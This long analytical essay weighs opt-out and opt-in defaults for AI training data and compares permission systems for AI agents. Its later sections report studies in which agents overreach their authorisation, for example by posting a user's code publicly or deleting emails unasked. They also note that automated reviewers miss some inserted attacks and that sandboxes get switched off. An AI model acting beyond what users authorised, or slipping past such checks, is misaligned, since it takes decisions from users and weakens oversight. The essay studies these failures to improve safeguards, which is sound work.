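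The dispute matters little for most websites. Lawenda estimates that between 0.005% and 0.092% of sites state a refusal in their terms pages, and that counting these refusals would add only about 5% to the German total. The dispute matters far more to picture agencies and publishers, where one clause may cover millions of works.

Szpunar's views on training have limited authority. He considered the training questions hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he answered them only for completeness. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) warns that some of his views on such matters are provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may rule first, as it is due to decide Kneschke's further appeal on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

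Shoptet's refusals are Content Signals, which software can read more easily than prose, so a court that followed Szpunar would probably accept them. But Sasson points out that Google's software discards robots.txt lines it doesn't recognise, and that no existing line counts under the new shared signal. So most Czech refusals may be legally valid and still go unread by some developers. Shoptet could presumably fix this for all its merchants by adding the new signal to its template.

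### Silence as a licence

The United States has no equivalent of Article 4. A developer that copies whole works to train a model needs a licence or an exception. Most rely on fair use, but whether it covers training remains unsettled. Pomerantz suggests in *Implied Licenses in the Age of AI* (2025) that courts may come to treat an owner's failure to refuse as permission, which would give developers another defence.

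An implied licence is permission that a court infers from conduct. Traditionally, courts found one only if someone requested a work and the creator made it, handed it over and intended that person to copy it. Nobody requests a web page in that sense, so several courts now look at the parties' conduct as a whole.

The leading online case is *Field v Google* (2006). Blake Field, a blogger, sued Google for storing and displaying copies of his pages. He knew that a "no-archive" tag would have prevented this and had chosen not to use it. The court held that Google could reasonably take his choice as permission, because the tag was a well-known industry standard and Google could not practically contact every website owner. In *Parker v Yahoo* (2008), another court reasoned the same way about an author who knew about robots.txt and didn't use it.

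Later courts set limits. In *MidlevelU v ACI* (2021), an appeals court refused to infer that a site owner who allowed search engines had also licensed a company to republish the site's articles from a news feed. In *Associated Press v Meltwater* (2013), a media-monitoring company argued that the news agency had licensed its copying by not blocking crawlers. The court disagreed, partly because this would force every copyright owner to take technical measures when the copier could have asked permission. Meltwater had also reserved the right to ignore some robots.txt instructions, which weakened its case for treating their absence as permission.

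Pomerantz draws two conditions from these cases. An industry practice must make it clear that doing nothing may count as permission, and the owner must have known how to refuse and chosen not to. She expects the argument to strengthen as refusal tools become standard. The shared signal of October 2026 makes refusing easier, but it would also help to meet the first condition, so not refusing would look more like a decision.

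The second condition, knowledge, is much harder to meet. Field knew what the tag did, but a florist whose platform writes her robots.txt file probably doesn't know the file exists. The owners who do know are mostly large publishers, and many of them have already refused. If courts keep the knowledge requirement, an implied licence will cover relatively few websites. If they drop it, they will have created something like the European opt-out, but without a legislature's vote or a duty on developers to look for refusals.

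Pomerantz also acknowledges that a search engine usually sends readers to the page it copied, while a trained model may compete with that page. She expects refusing training to be harder for small businesses than for companies with lawyers and technical staff.

Szpunar rejected a similar argument in the Hungarian case. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Google had claimed an implied licence to reuse freely accessible articles in Gemini's answers. One of Szpunar's reasons was that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find in search. A publisher's decision not to block the bots is therefore weak evidence that it agreed to the reuse, since blocking them could lose it readers.

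Yet Szpunar also wrote that publishers' ability to block scraping gives them a strong bargaining position. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the two statements are inconsistent, because a chatbot can use other publishers if it loses one, while a publisher can't replace Google's search engine. The problem is more serious for chatbot answers than for training, because a site can use Google-Extended to refuse training without blocking Google's search crawler.

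### Two attempts to reverse the copyright default

The United States has already had one large-scale attempt to turn copyright into an opt-out system. Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking the copyright owners, and authors and publishers sued the following year. The parties negotiated a settlement on behalf of nearly everyone who owned rights in the books. Under its terms, Google would pay $125 million and could sell access to whole out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected.

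Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. He reasoned that the lawsuit was about scanning books and showing short extracts, while the settlement would have gone much further by licensing future sales of entire works. He thought making owners come forward to protect their rights, after Google had copied their books without permission, was contrary to the purpose of copyright. He suggested that an opt-in settlement would address many of the objections. He also thought Congress was better placed than a court to decide what should happen to books whose owners nobody could find.

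That last point limits the precedent. Chin was deciding whether a few authors and a company could bind millions of absent owners through a private agreement. He didn't rule out a legislature adopting an opt-out, as the EU's has. The case is stronger authority against an implied licence, because that would also let a court change the default for owners who had never taken part.

The later rulings show that defeating an opt-out does not guarantee an opt-in. In 2013 Chin held that scanning the books and showing extracts was fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Authors kept control over sales of their whole books, but they had no legal right to refuse the scanning and lost the payments the settlement had offered. If American courts decide that training is fair use, a robots.txt refusal may likewise have no force in copyright law, although a company could still choose to honour it.

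British copyright law allows text and data mining without a licence only for non-commercial research, so a company that copies works in Britain to train a model generally needs the owner's permission. In December 2024 the British government proposed a rule close to the European one, which would let commercial developers use works unless the owner refused, with more transparency about training data. Among people who answered the online consultation, 88% wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's plan.

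Consultation respondents are self-selected, and creative organisations had campaigned hard. Still, 3% was very little support for the government's preferred option, and the government withdrew its preference in 2026. Its review was still under way in August, and British law kept its old default.

### Do crawlers obey?

A refusal that courts recognise may still fail if crawlers don't read it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues varied the robots.txt instructions on a university's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. However, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues of tools for protecting artists' work found that most of the crawlers large companies use to gather training data respected robots.txt, while crawlers that fetch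 a page because a user has asked an AI assistant about it often did not.

The distinction between training and assistance may explain some of this disagreement. A company can argue that an assistant fetching one page for one person is closer to a browser than to a crawler. Owners may not accept this, but ignoring their refusal for this purpose is different from ignoring it to collect training data. Both studies are from 2025, before the companies promised to honour a shared signal, and neither could track companies that don't identify their bots.

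The new shared signal will make compliance harder to check. A site's server records every visit, so an owner who has told GPTBot to stay out can see whether it came anyway. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains that the signal governs how companies use content, not whether bots may fetch it. A crawler could therefore visit for a permitted purpose, such as search, and the owner could not see whether the page later entered a training set. Abu-Fadel (2026) stresses in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that publishers will depend on the companies to keep their word.

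European law gives owners a little more. According to KIberblick, Szpunar pointed to the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. But under the Commission's template, large developers need to name only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. That list may include a newspaper, but it will almost certainly leave out small sites such as a flower shop's.

The burden of proof could be more useful than the summaries. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the Hamburg court made rightholders responsible for posting a machine-readable refusal and users of the data responsible for proving that they complied. A developer that wants to rely on the exception should therefore keep a dated copy of each site's robots.txt file with the pages it collected. Otherwise, it might be unable to show that the site hadn't refused when its crawler visited. The date matters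 because the Shoptet refusals, for example, appeared only in the late summer of 2026 and probably don't make earlier copying unlawful.

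## What developers lose when people must opt in

Developers lose some text when they honour every refusal, and they would lose far more if they needed permission for every page. Defenders of opt-out argue that everyone who uses AI would then get worse models. They claim that developers would have too little good data, that volunteers' data would misrepresent everyone else, and that bargaining with millions of people would cost more than their data is worth.

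### Training without the sites that refuse

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the first claim. They took FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every page whose site refused AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when the page was collected. This cut the text by 8%. They then trained one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the full collection and another on the filtered one.

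In a second experiment, a model trained only on the filtered text went through a final stage of training, with or without pages from refusing sites in one field, such as medicine or news.

| Test | With refusing sites | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (average of ten tests) | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Facts from *New York Times* articles | 28.9 | 27.5 |
| Biomedical research (second experiment) | 63.0 | 61.4 |
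| Public health and science facts (second experiment) | 46.9 | 44.5 |
| Reuters news (second experiment) | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Fan and colleagues found that a model trained without the sites that refused did no worse on general knowledge, but did worse on facts from tables and lists and on questions designed to mislead it. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well barely changed its general knowledge. The clearest loss was in medicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the good text. The *New York Times* result is weak evidence, because the questions had four options and guessing would score 25%.

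Refusals may still harm developers, for three reasons. Both models in the first experiment trained on 100 billion tokens, so it tested the effect of changing the mix of text, not of having less text. Larger models also memorise more and might lose more. Finally, some refusals failed because other sites had republished the articles. The filter reduced the share of documents containing a long passage from the *New York Times* only from 0.354% to 0.267%, so developers might lose more if refusals also covered republished copies.

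Good sources are also more likely to refuse. Lawenda cites a 2026 study in which 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

A Swiss project has since applied the same kind of filter to much larger models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project's smaller model scores higher on knowledge tests than comparable fully open models, which are published along with their training data. Fully open models still trail the best other models. But the project didn't train a matching model that included data from the sites that refused, so we can't tell how much of that gap is due to the refusals.

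Xu and colleagues also show that excluding domains known to refuse would remove about 2% of one image collection, while keeping only domains that appear in their database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%. The second rule isn't quite an opt-in, since a listed site may never have agreed to anything, but it shows how much a developer can lose by excluding every site it knows nothing about.

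### Training only on text with permission

Openly licensed text comes closer to an opt-in, because the owner has taken a step to let others reuse it. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of openly licensed and out-of-copyright text. A 7-billion-parameter model they trained on a trillion tokens of it beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half the tests, and did especially well at programming. It was weaker on everyday common sense, probably because the collection has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

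Kandpal and colleagues also had too little data. To train a second model on two trillion tokens, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. They compared it with a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, which did much better. But that model also had a far larger budget, so the gap can't be attributed to the licences alone.

In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) compared nine datasets more fairly by using the same training method on each. At every model size, two of the three permissively licensed datasets did worse than every carefully filtered dataset of mixed or unspecified licence. The third, MixtureVitae, started near the bottom but almost caught up with FineWeb-Edu in the largest models. Its gains came almost entirely from two of the eleven tests, and FineWeb-Edu still led by 0.64 to 0.59 on the other nine.

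MixtureVitae also contains a lot of text written by other AI models. Kandpal and colleagues had avoided such text because those models may have been trained on unlicensed work. If so, a developer that uses their output is indirectly using that work without asking the people who wrote it.

An opt-in would probably hurt smaller languages more. The largest collection of openly licensed German text, compiled for *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025), holds about 155 billion tokens, roughly 1% of what the first Apertus models used across all languages. But open licences are only a rough guide to what an opt-in would yield. Many owners who never chose an open licence might agree to training if someone asked or paid them, and some who chose one years ago weren't thinking of AI.

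### What conversations add

Developers say they want chats because chats show how people actually use the product. In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic said that users who allowed training would help improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its detection of harmful content more accurate. It gave the example of a programmer who fixes a bug with the model's help and so shows which answers worked. OpenAI likewise tells users that their conversations make its models more accurate, more capable and safer, but neither company put a number on the improvement.

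Public research suggests that training on user conversations improves models, but unevenly. Much of this research uses WildChat, a set of one million ChatGPT conversations that researchers collected with users' opt-in consent (*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, 2026). *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained a small model on 14,000 of these conversations and improved its scores on every test. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on long, complex ones. One difficulty is that most follow-up messages give no explicit feedback on the previous answer. *WildReward* (2026) put the share at about 82%.

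If 14,000 volunteered conversations can improve a small model, an opt-in is unlikely to leave a large provider short of data. If 5% of its 100 million users agreed, it would have chats from five million people. But a leading model may need far more data to improve, and a start-up with 20,000 users would get only 1,000 volunteers at the same rate. Anthropic was already a leading developer when it trained on consumer chats only with permission, so training on them by default isn't essential, but we can't tell from this what Anthropic lost by needing permission.

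### Who volunteers

Even five million volunteers can give a false picture. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot equally often, and 200 of them are programmers. The model gets 10% of the programmers' requests wrong and 30% of everyone else's, so its true error rate is 26%. If half the programmers share their chats but only 5% of the others do, the provider sees 100 programmers and 40 other people. The error rate in their chats is about 16%, so the model looks much better than it is. In general:

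distortion = share who don't volunteer × (volunteers' average − everyone else's average)

Here the distortion is 0.86 × (15.7 − 27.7), or about −10 percentage points. The statistical case for opt-out is that it reduces this distortion by leaving fewer users missing. If only 10% were missing and the two groups differed by the same 12 points, the distortion would be just 1.2 points.

A provider that knows its users' occupations can correct for this by counting each programmer twice and each other volunteer 20 times, which brings the estimate back to 26%. But the correction works only if the 40 non-programmers who volunteered resemble the 760 who stayed out. If people with embarrassing medical questions never volunteer, and the model handles those questions worst, neither reweighting nor adding more volunteers of the same kind will reveal the problem.

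Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. In *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to reuse health records for research. In an Australian study, researchers randomly assigned about 1,100 mothers to an opt-in or an opt-out for linking their babies' vaccination and hospital records. Only 21% of the opt-in group agreed, while 96% of the opt-out group stayed in. In the opt-in group, mothers with a university education were over three times as likely to agree as those who had left school at about 16. The opt-out group showed no significant difference by education or income, but only 25 mothers in it refused, too few to support a firm conclusion.

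Requiring people to opt in can also leave out those whose data matters most. Among patients whom doctors asked to join a New Zealand breast cancer register, 13% of those who didn't consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who did. Some of the patients who didn't consent may never have received the form.

Even so, 84% of people agreed across the review's 13 studies that used only an opt-in. Pooled consent was about 57% when the request came by post, but 90% when it was part of registration or intake. A chatbot provider could similarly expect more agreement from a question at sign-up than from a switch in a menu, though people may trust a hospital's researchers more than an AI company.

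Skewed data also causes different problems in training than in medicine. An epidemiologist measuring how common a side effect is needs a sample that resembles the population, whereas training a model mainly requires enough good examples of each kind of request. A developer can pay people to write the kinds that volunteers rarely send.

The few studies of people who donate their chats have reached different conclusions about how unusual donors are. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, were more likely to donate their logs if they were single, had used chatbots for longer or disclosed more about themselves, while the most intensive users were less likely to donate. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared 425 people who donated records of their work on a survey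 platform with 342 who did not, and found that the two groups used ChatGPT almost equally often. But all 767 had previously donated their ChatGPT histories, so the study had already lost most of the reluctant people. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) warns that WildChat over-represents heavy users.

### What a privacy law did to travel data

Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied the GDPR's effects in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, using records from a company that observes shoppers across many travel websites. They compared how the company's data changed where the GDPR applied and where it didn't. Under the GDPR, the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers. It could follow the rest for longer, and their average value to advertisers rose, which made up for part of the loss.

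The likely explanation is that cautious shoppers used to delete their cookies, so each looked like a series of new customers who never came back. Once they could opt out, those false records disappeared and the remaining data became more reliable.

This benefit probably won't carry over to chats, because a chatbot account already ties a user's conversations together. The 12.5% figure doesn't carry over well either, because websites wrote their own consent banners, and a neutrally worded question about AI training might lead many more people to refuse. With chats too, though, the value lost need not be proportional to the number of people lost.

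### Something to sell

Under an opt-in, a developer that wants a newspaper's archive has to offer the newspaper something. Under an opt-out, the developer can use the archive without offering anything until the newspaper refuses, which a large publisher can do with a few lines of text. One large publisher told Brookings that it blocks AI companies "unless they come to the table with a licensing agreement". Some refusals are therefore attempts to negotiate a license, and counting them all as lost data exaggerates what developers would lose if they paid. The choice of default matters more to small owners, who may never refuse and so never get an offer.

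Publishers used to let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them readers. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew study in which 900 Americans clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and on 15% when it didn't. Pew doesn't claim the summaries caused the difference, but publishers who expect fewer readers have more reason to ask for money.

Licensing can work where a few organisations control a lot of text. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) used Norwegian books and newspapers with rightholders' consent, drawing on the national library's collection and on agreements with two broadcasters and two newspaper groups. But completed deals are a poor guide to the cost of asking everyone, because they exclude failed negotiations. Their price may also cover fresh news, a clean archive or protection from a lawsuit,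 none of which a hobby blogger can offer.

Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. The largest companies could probably afford that, given what they expect to spend on AI, but finding those people is harder. Suppose 10 million pages are worth 10 cents each to a developer, and it costs $5 per page to trace the owner and agree terms. The developer would spend $50 million to get $1 million worth of text.

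Social media platforms avoid this cost by using their terms of service to take a licence from every user, and they can then sell these licences on in one contract. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, calls this solution cynical and argues that states should use consumer law to require an opt-in. It also doubts that developers could pay so many users individually. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) cites earlier research recommending that representatives manage consent for creative workers. That would spread the cost of negotiating over many workers, but each would have less say over her own work.

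Chatbot users are still easy to ask, because the provider already has an account for each of them and a screen on which to ask. It could even offer a discount or a higher usage limit in return for training, though that would attract people who are short of money and skew the data in a new way.

### The comparison nobody has published

No provider appears to have published a comparison of the same model trained on opt-in chats and on opt-out chats. A provider could run one by randomly assigning new users to a neutral question or to a clearly announced opt-out. It would then train four copies of one model:

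| Training data | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| No chats | The starting point |
| Chats from the opt-in group | What volunteers add |
| Chats from the opt-out group, cut to the same number | The effect of who volunteers |
| All chats from the opt-out group | The effect of having more data |

The tests should include the kinds of requests that refusers make, which a paid, representative panel could write without anyone using the refusers' chats. The difference between the second and fourth copies would help estimate how much a provider gains from each additional person in the training data, which the earlier cost formula had to assume. If that difference is close to zero, a provider loses little by asking first. If it is large, the provider could use the third copy to decide whether to look for more volunteers or different ones.

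## Does asking before each action protect the user?

Anthropic has published a comparison between defaults for agents, but a similar comparison is missing for training data. A research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command in a permission prompt, and Anthropic compared their answers with the decisions of a second AI model. The testers refused about one command in seven, while the model blocked nearly nine in ten. Anthropic cited this result when it made the model's review the default.

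A smaller study suggests the opposite. In it, people with no software background refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Both results can be right if the value of a prompt depends heavily on what it says and what the person is doing when it appears.

### Five ways to control an agent

Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder. Permission systems handle this in five main ways, and many products combine several of them.

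| Design | What happens |
|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | The agent waits until the user clicks "Allow" |
| Standing rules | The program applies the user's rule for deletions, which may itself be "ask me" |
| Sandbox | The deletion works only if the folder is inside the area the agent can reach |
| Automated review | A second model allows the deletion, blocks it or refers it to the user |
| No checks | The agent deletes the folder |

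Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed systems, nearly all from research papers, with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The proposals often aimed to require little work from the user, give rules a precise formal meaning, and enforce them with ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. None of the 21 achieved all three aims.

The commercial agents Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 tended towards extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and could open Gmail without asking.

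A sandbox avoids most permission requests by limiting what the agent can access. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that sandboxes were often too strict and too loose at once. They can block a legitimate test or build, and the program then offers to run the command outside the sandbox. After enough of these offers, people turn the sandbox off. Even with the sandbox on, the agent can delete anything inside it.

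Standing rules about commands have a different weakness, which is that they can miss other ways of doing the same thing. A rule that forbids "rm", the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a short Python program from deleting the same files.

### Why Anthropic stopped asking

By default, Claude Code also used to ask before reading files outside its starting folder, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A model now checks the agent's actions and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually tries another route or asks the user. Claude Code returns to the ordinary prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

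Users who had already chosen a default kept it, though some saw a one-time question about switching. Enterprise customers at first had to enable automated review themselves, which gave their administrators time to consider it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that automated review became the starting mode on every plan as of version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would get the same default on Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week.

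Anthropic's main reason was that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that users of Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, approved 97.1% of requests in a sample week.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of commands are useful and harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more telling. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are evidently willing to say no to some questions, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

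Many users avoid the prompts, as one would expect when a default keeps interrupting them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, as did 13.4% of Kiro sessions in Amazon's sample. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost any action. Automated review sets these broad rules aside, so it may be stricter than the old default for the people who wrote them.

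Developers' accounts suggest that habit plays a large part in how they respond to permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then asked 107 more about permissions. About 48% of the larger group said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that prompts defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

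Users who check an agent's code carefully don't seem much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a gap that could easily be chance. Users who knew of a security incident or worrying practice were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve actions faster.

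These percentages are rough because they come from volunteers' self-reports, and Wu and colleagues had to discard almost two thirds of the submissions, many because people had finished too quickly. Still, both they and the companies' usage data suggest that many people don't treat each prompt as a fresh decision.

### What the 1,053 testers missed

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic's study had testers work on code in an environment set up for the purpose. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in how they answered prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing harmful ran.

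Anthropic reports that the testers refused 143 of the commands and the automated reviewer blocked 937. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed, so 137 commands were rejected by both.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

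If either the testers or the reviewer could have stopped a command, the number stopped would have risen from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that it missed. They caught 6, perhaps because the commands the reviewer missed were harder for anyone to recognise.

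Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level.

The test probably made the testers look worse than ordinary users. The testers had nothing to lose, and a programmer might read more carefully when her own database is at risk. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a scare.

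The test also doesn't measure whether the reviewer allows harmless commands. Every planted command was dangerous, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't say how often its reviewer blocks harmless commands. One customer, Gusto, reported at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure includes justified blocks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. This supports the new default, but less firmly than an experiment would. Automated review was still optional, so the people who used it may have been doing different work from those who approved actions manually. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions,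 and a model did the grading.

The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. If some of those users had just left the training switch on, Anthropic's evidence for a default on agent permissions depends partly on the default for training data.

### Why people did better with everyday tasks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant that attempted 18 actions during a simulated day of email and travel. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

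One group answered a prompt for every action. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, one each for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information. Each rule let the assistant act, made it ask first, or forbade the action.

| | Prompt for each action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
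|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Yan's reviewer could not block anything. It referred ten actions to the participants, including all seven overreaches, so the 53.9% measures how often people refused. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped every overreach, but also three necessary actions, one of them the ride to the airport.

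The result for standing rules is more surprising, because people wrote those rules themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%), which only postponed the decision. When prompted, the rule writers approved 67% of the overreaches they saw, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt.

Selection explains part of that difference, since people who strongly opposed an action could forbid it in advance and never see the prompt. But it can't explain the low overall figure of 39.6%, which already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already protected themselves. Yan's data can't confirm this, but participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

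The standing-rules group is small, and Yan recruited some of its members after random assignment had ended. The result is similar when only the original participants are counted, but that leaves just 16 people in the standing-rules group. The difference between standing rules and a prompt for every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between standing rules and automated review did not.

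Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreaches, while Anthropic's testers refused under 14% of dangerous commands. A difference in stakes can't explain the gap, because neither group had anything real at stake. Fatigue explains only some of it, because the testers refused just 17% even early in a session.

The wording of the prompts probably matters more. Yan's prompts used plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages", so participants needed no expertise to see that nobody had asked for that. Coding agents usually show the command itself. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

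The two groups also had different tasks. Yan told participants to make decisions as the assistant acted, while the testers were trying to get some coding done. More than a third of the assistant's actions in Yan's study were overreach, so someone who had just refused a lounge pass had good reason to read the next prompt. But a programmer who has approved fifty harmless commands would reasonably expect the next to be harmless too.

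Approving an overreach is not always a mistake. Of the 34 people who saw every prompt, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them may have thought it a good idea. Excluding that call, this group blocked 68% of the overreaches. The testers had no comparable excuse for approving a clearly dangerous command.

A useful study would show the same coders the same dangerous actions in two forms, as a raw command and as a description of what would happen. If the descriptions brought the coders' refusal rate anywhere near 60%, much of the case against prompts would apply only to badly written ones.

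### How often agents overreach

The value of any check also depends on how often the agent does something wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of overreach. An agent may turn a request for information into an action, or it may act on people or matters that the request didn't cover.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases for *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose an error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there from the user's account. They ran each task with four models, three agent programs and two levels of reasoning effort, with no permission system. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

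Zhang and colleagues designed every task to put some pressure on the agent to overreach, so one in five is not the rate in ordinary use. The same caution applies to the email tasks in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026). When tempted to contact people without permission, Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 22 of 56 trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 of 54, but another system did in only 3 of 57.

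Agents in Zhang and colleagues' study could choose to consult a simulated user. They overreached in 14.0% of the runs where they did this before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may not explain the difference, because an agent that asks may also be more cautious in other ways. Even 14.0% is discouraging, since the simulated user never got tired and refused every overreach that an agent proposed. An agent that decides when to ask can ask about one action and overreach on another. A permission system outside the model at least ensures that the user is asked.

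### What automated review misses

In Anthropic's test, the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research gave it a harder test by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it in response. Anthropic warns that the attacks are more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so the miss rate doesn't apply to everyday use.

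Ambiguous requests may be a bigger problem than obviously dangerous commands. If a user writes "clean up the old branches" in a shared project, the reviewer has to guess which branches count as old and whether a colleague's are included. Yan cites an independent stress test by Ji and colleagues, also from 2026, that used deliberately ambiguous prompts to test Claude Code's automated review. The automated systems let through some actions that exceeded the user's authority. Anthropic has changed its reviewer since then, but even a better model can't recover an intention the user never expressed.

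*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of automated approvers, notes that Claude Code's reviewer doesn't check file operations that the program already allows inside the working folder. Skipping these checks saves time, but in 58% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harm apparently stayed inside the project.

A reviewer that looks mainly for harm may also miss harmless overreach. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overreached about as often when the action did no direct harm (20.8%) as when it did (17.9%). In their opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes a few promotional emails itself. The user loses nothing of value, but the agent made a decision she hadn't asked it to make.

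In Amazon's figures, automated review interrupted users far less often than the older system did, and the two stopped a similarly small number of actions. During a week of use by Amazon's own staff, rules settled about 700 of every 1,000 actions and a model reviewed the other 300. The model sent about 6 of those to the user and blocked fewer than 3. Under the older system, Kiro had asked customers about 158 of every 1,000 actions, and they had refused about 5. Amazon hasn't shown that the two systems stopped the same actions, and the users were different.

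Amazon also chose a different default from Anthropic's. Its automated review, released in November 2026, stays off until the user turns it on.

### When a model gives the permission

A user who clicks "Allow" has consented to an action, at least formally. When a reviewing model lets the action through because it looks safe and fits the request, nobody has consented to it. Like a judge's hypothetical bargain, the model's assessment may still be a good reason to let the action go ahead.

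The user may still have consented to automated review as a way of deciding which actions to allow, though not to any particular deletion. Similarly, a manager who tells an assistant to use his judgment has authorised him to send letters without approving each one. A user who reads about automated review and turns it on has given much the same authorisation, but one who gets it by default has given less. Anthropic shows users a notice and lets them switch back with a keyboard shortcut, so their silence is stronger evidence of consent than it would be if the setting were hidden in a menu.

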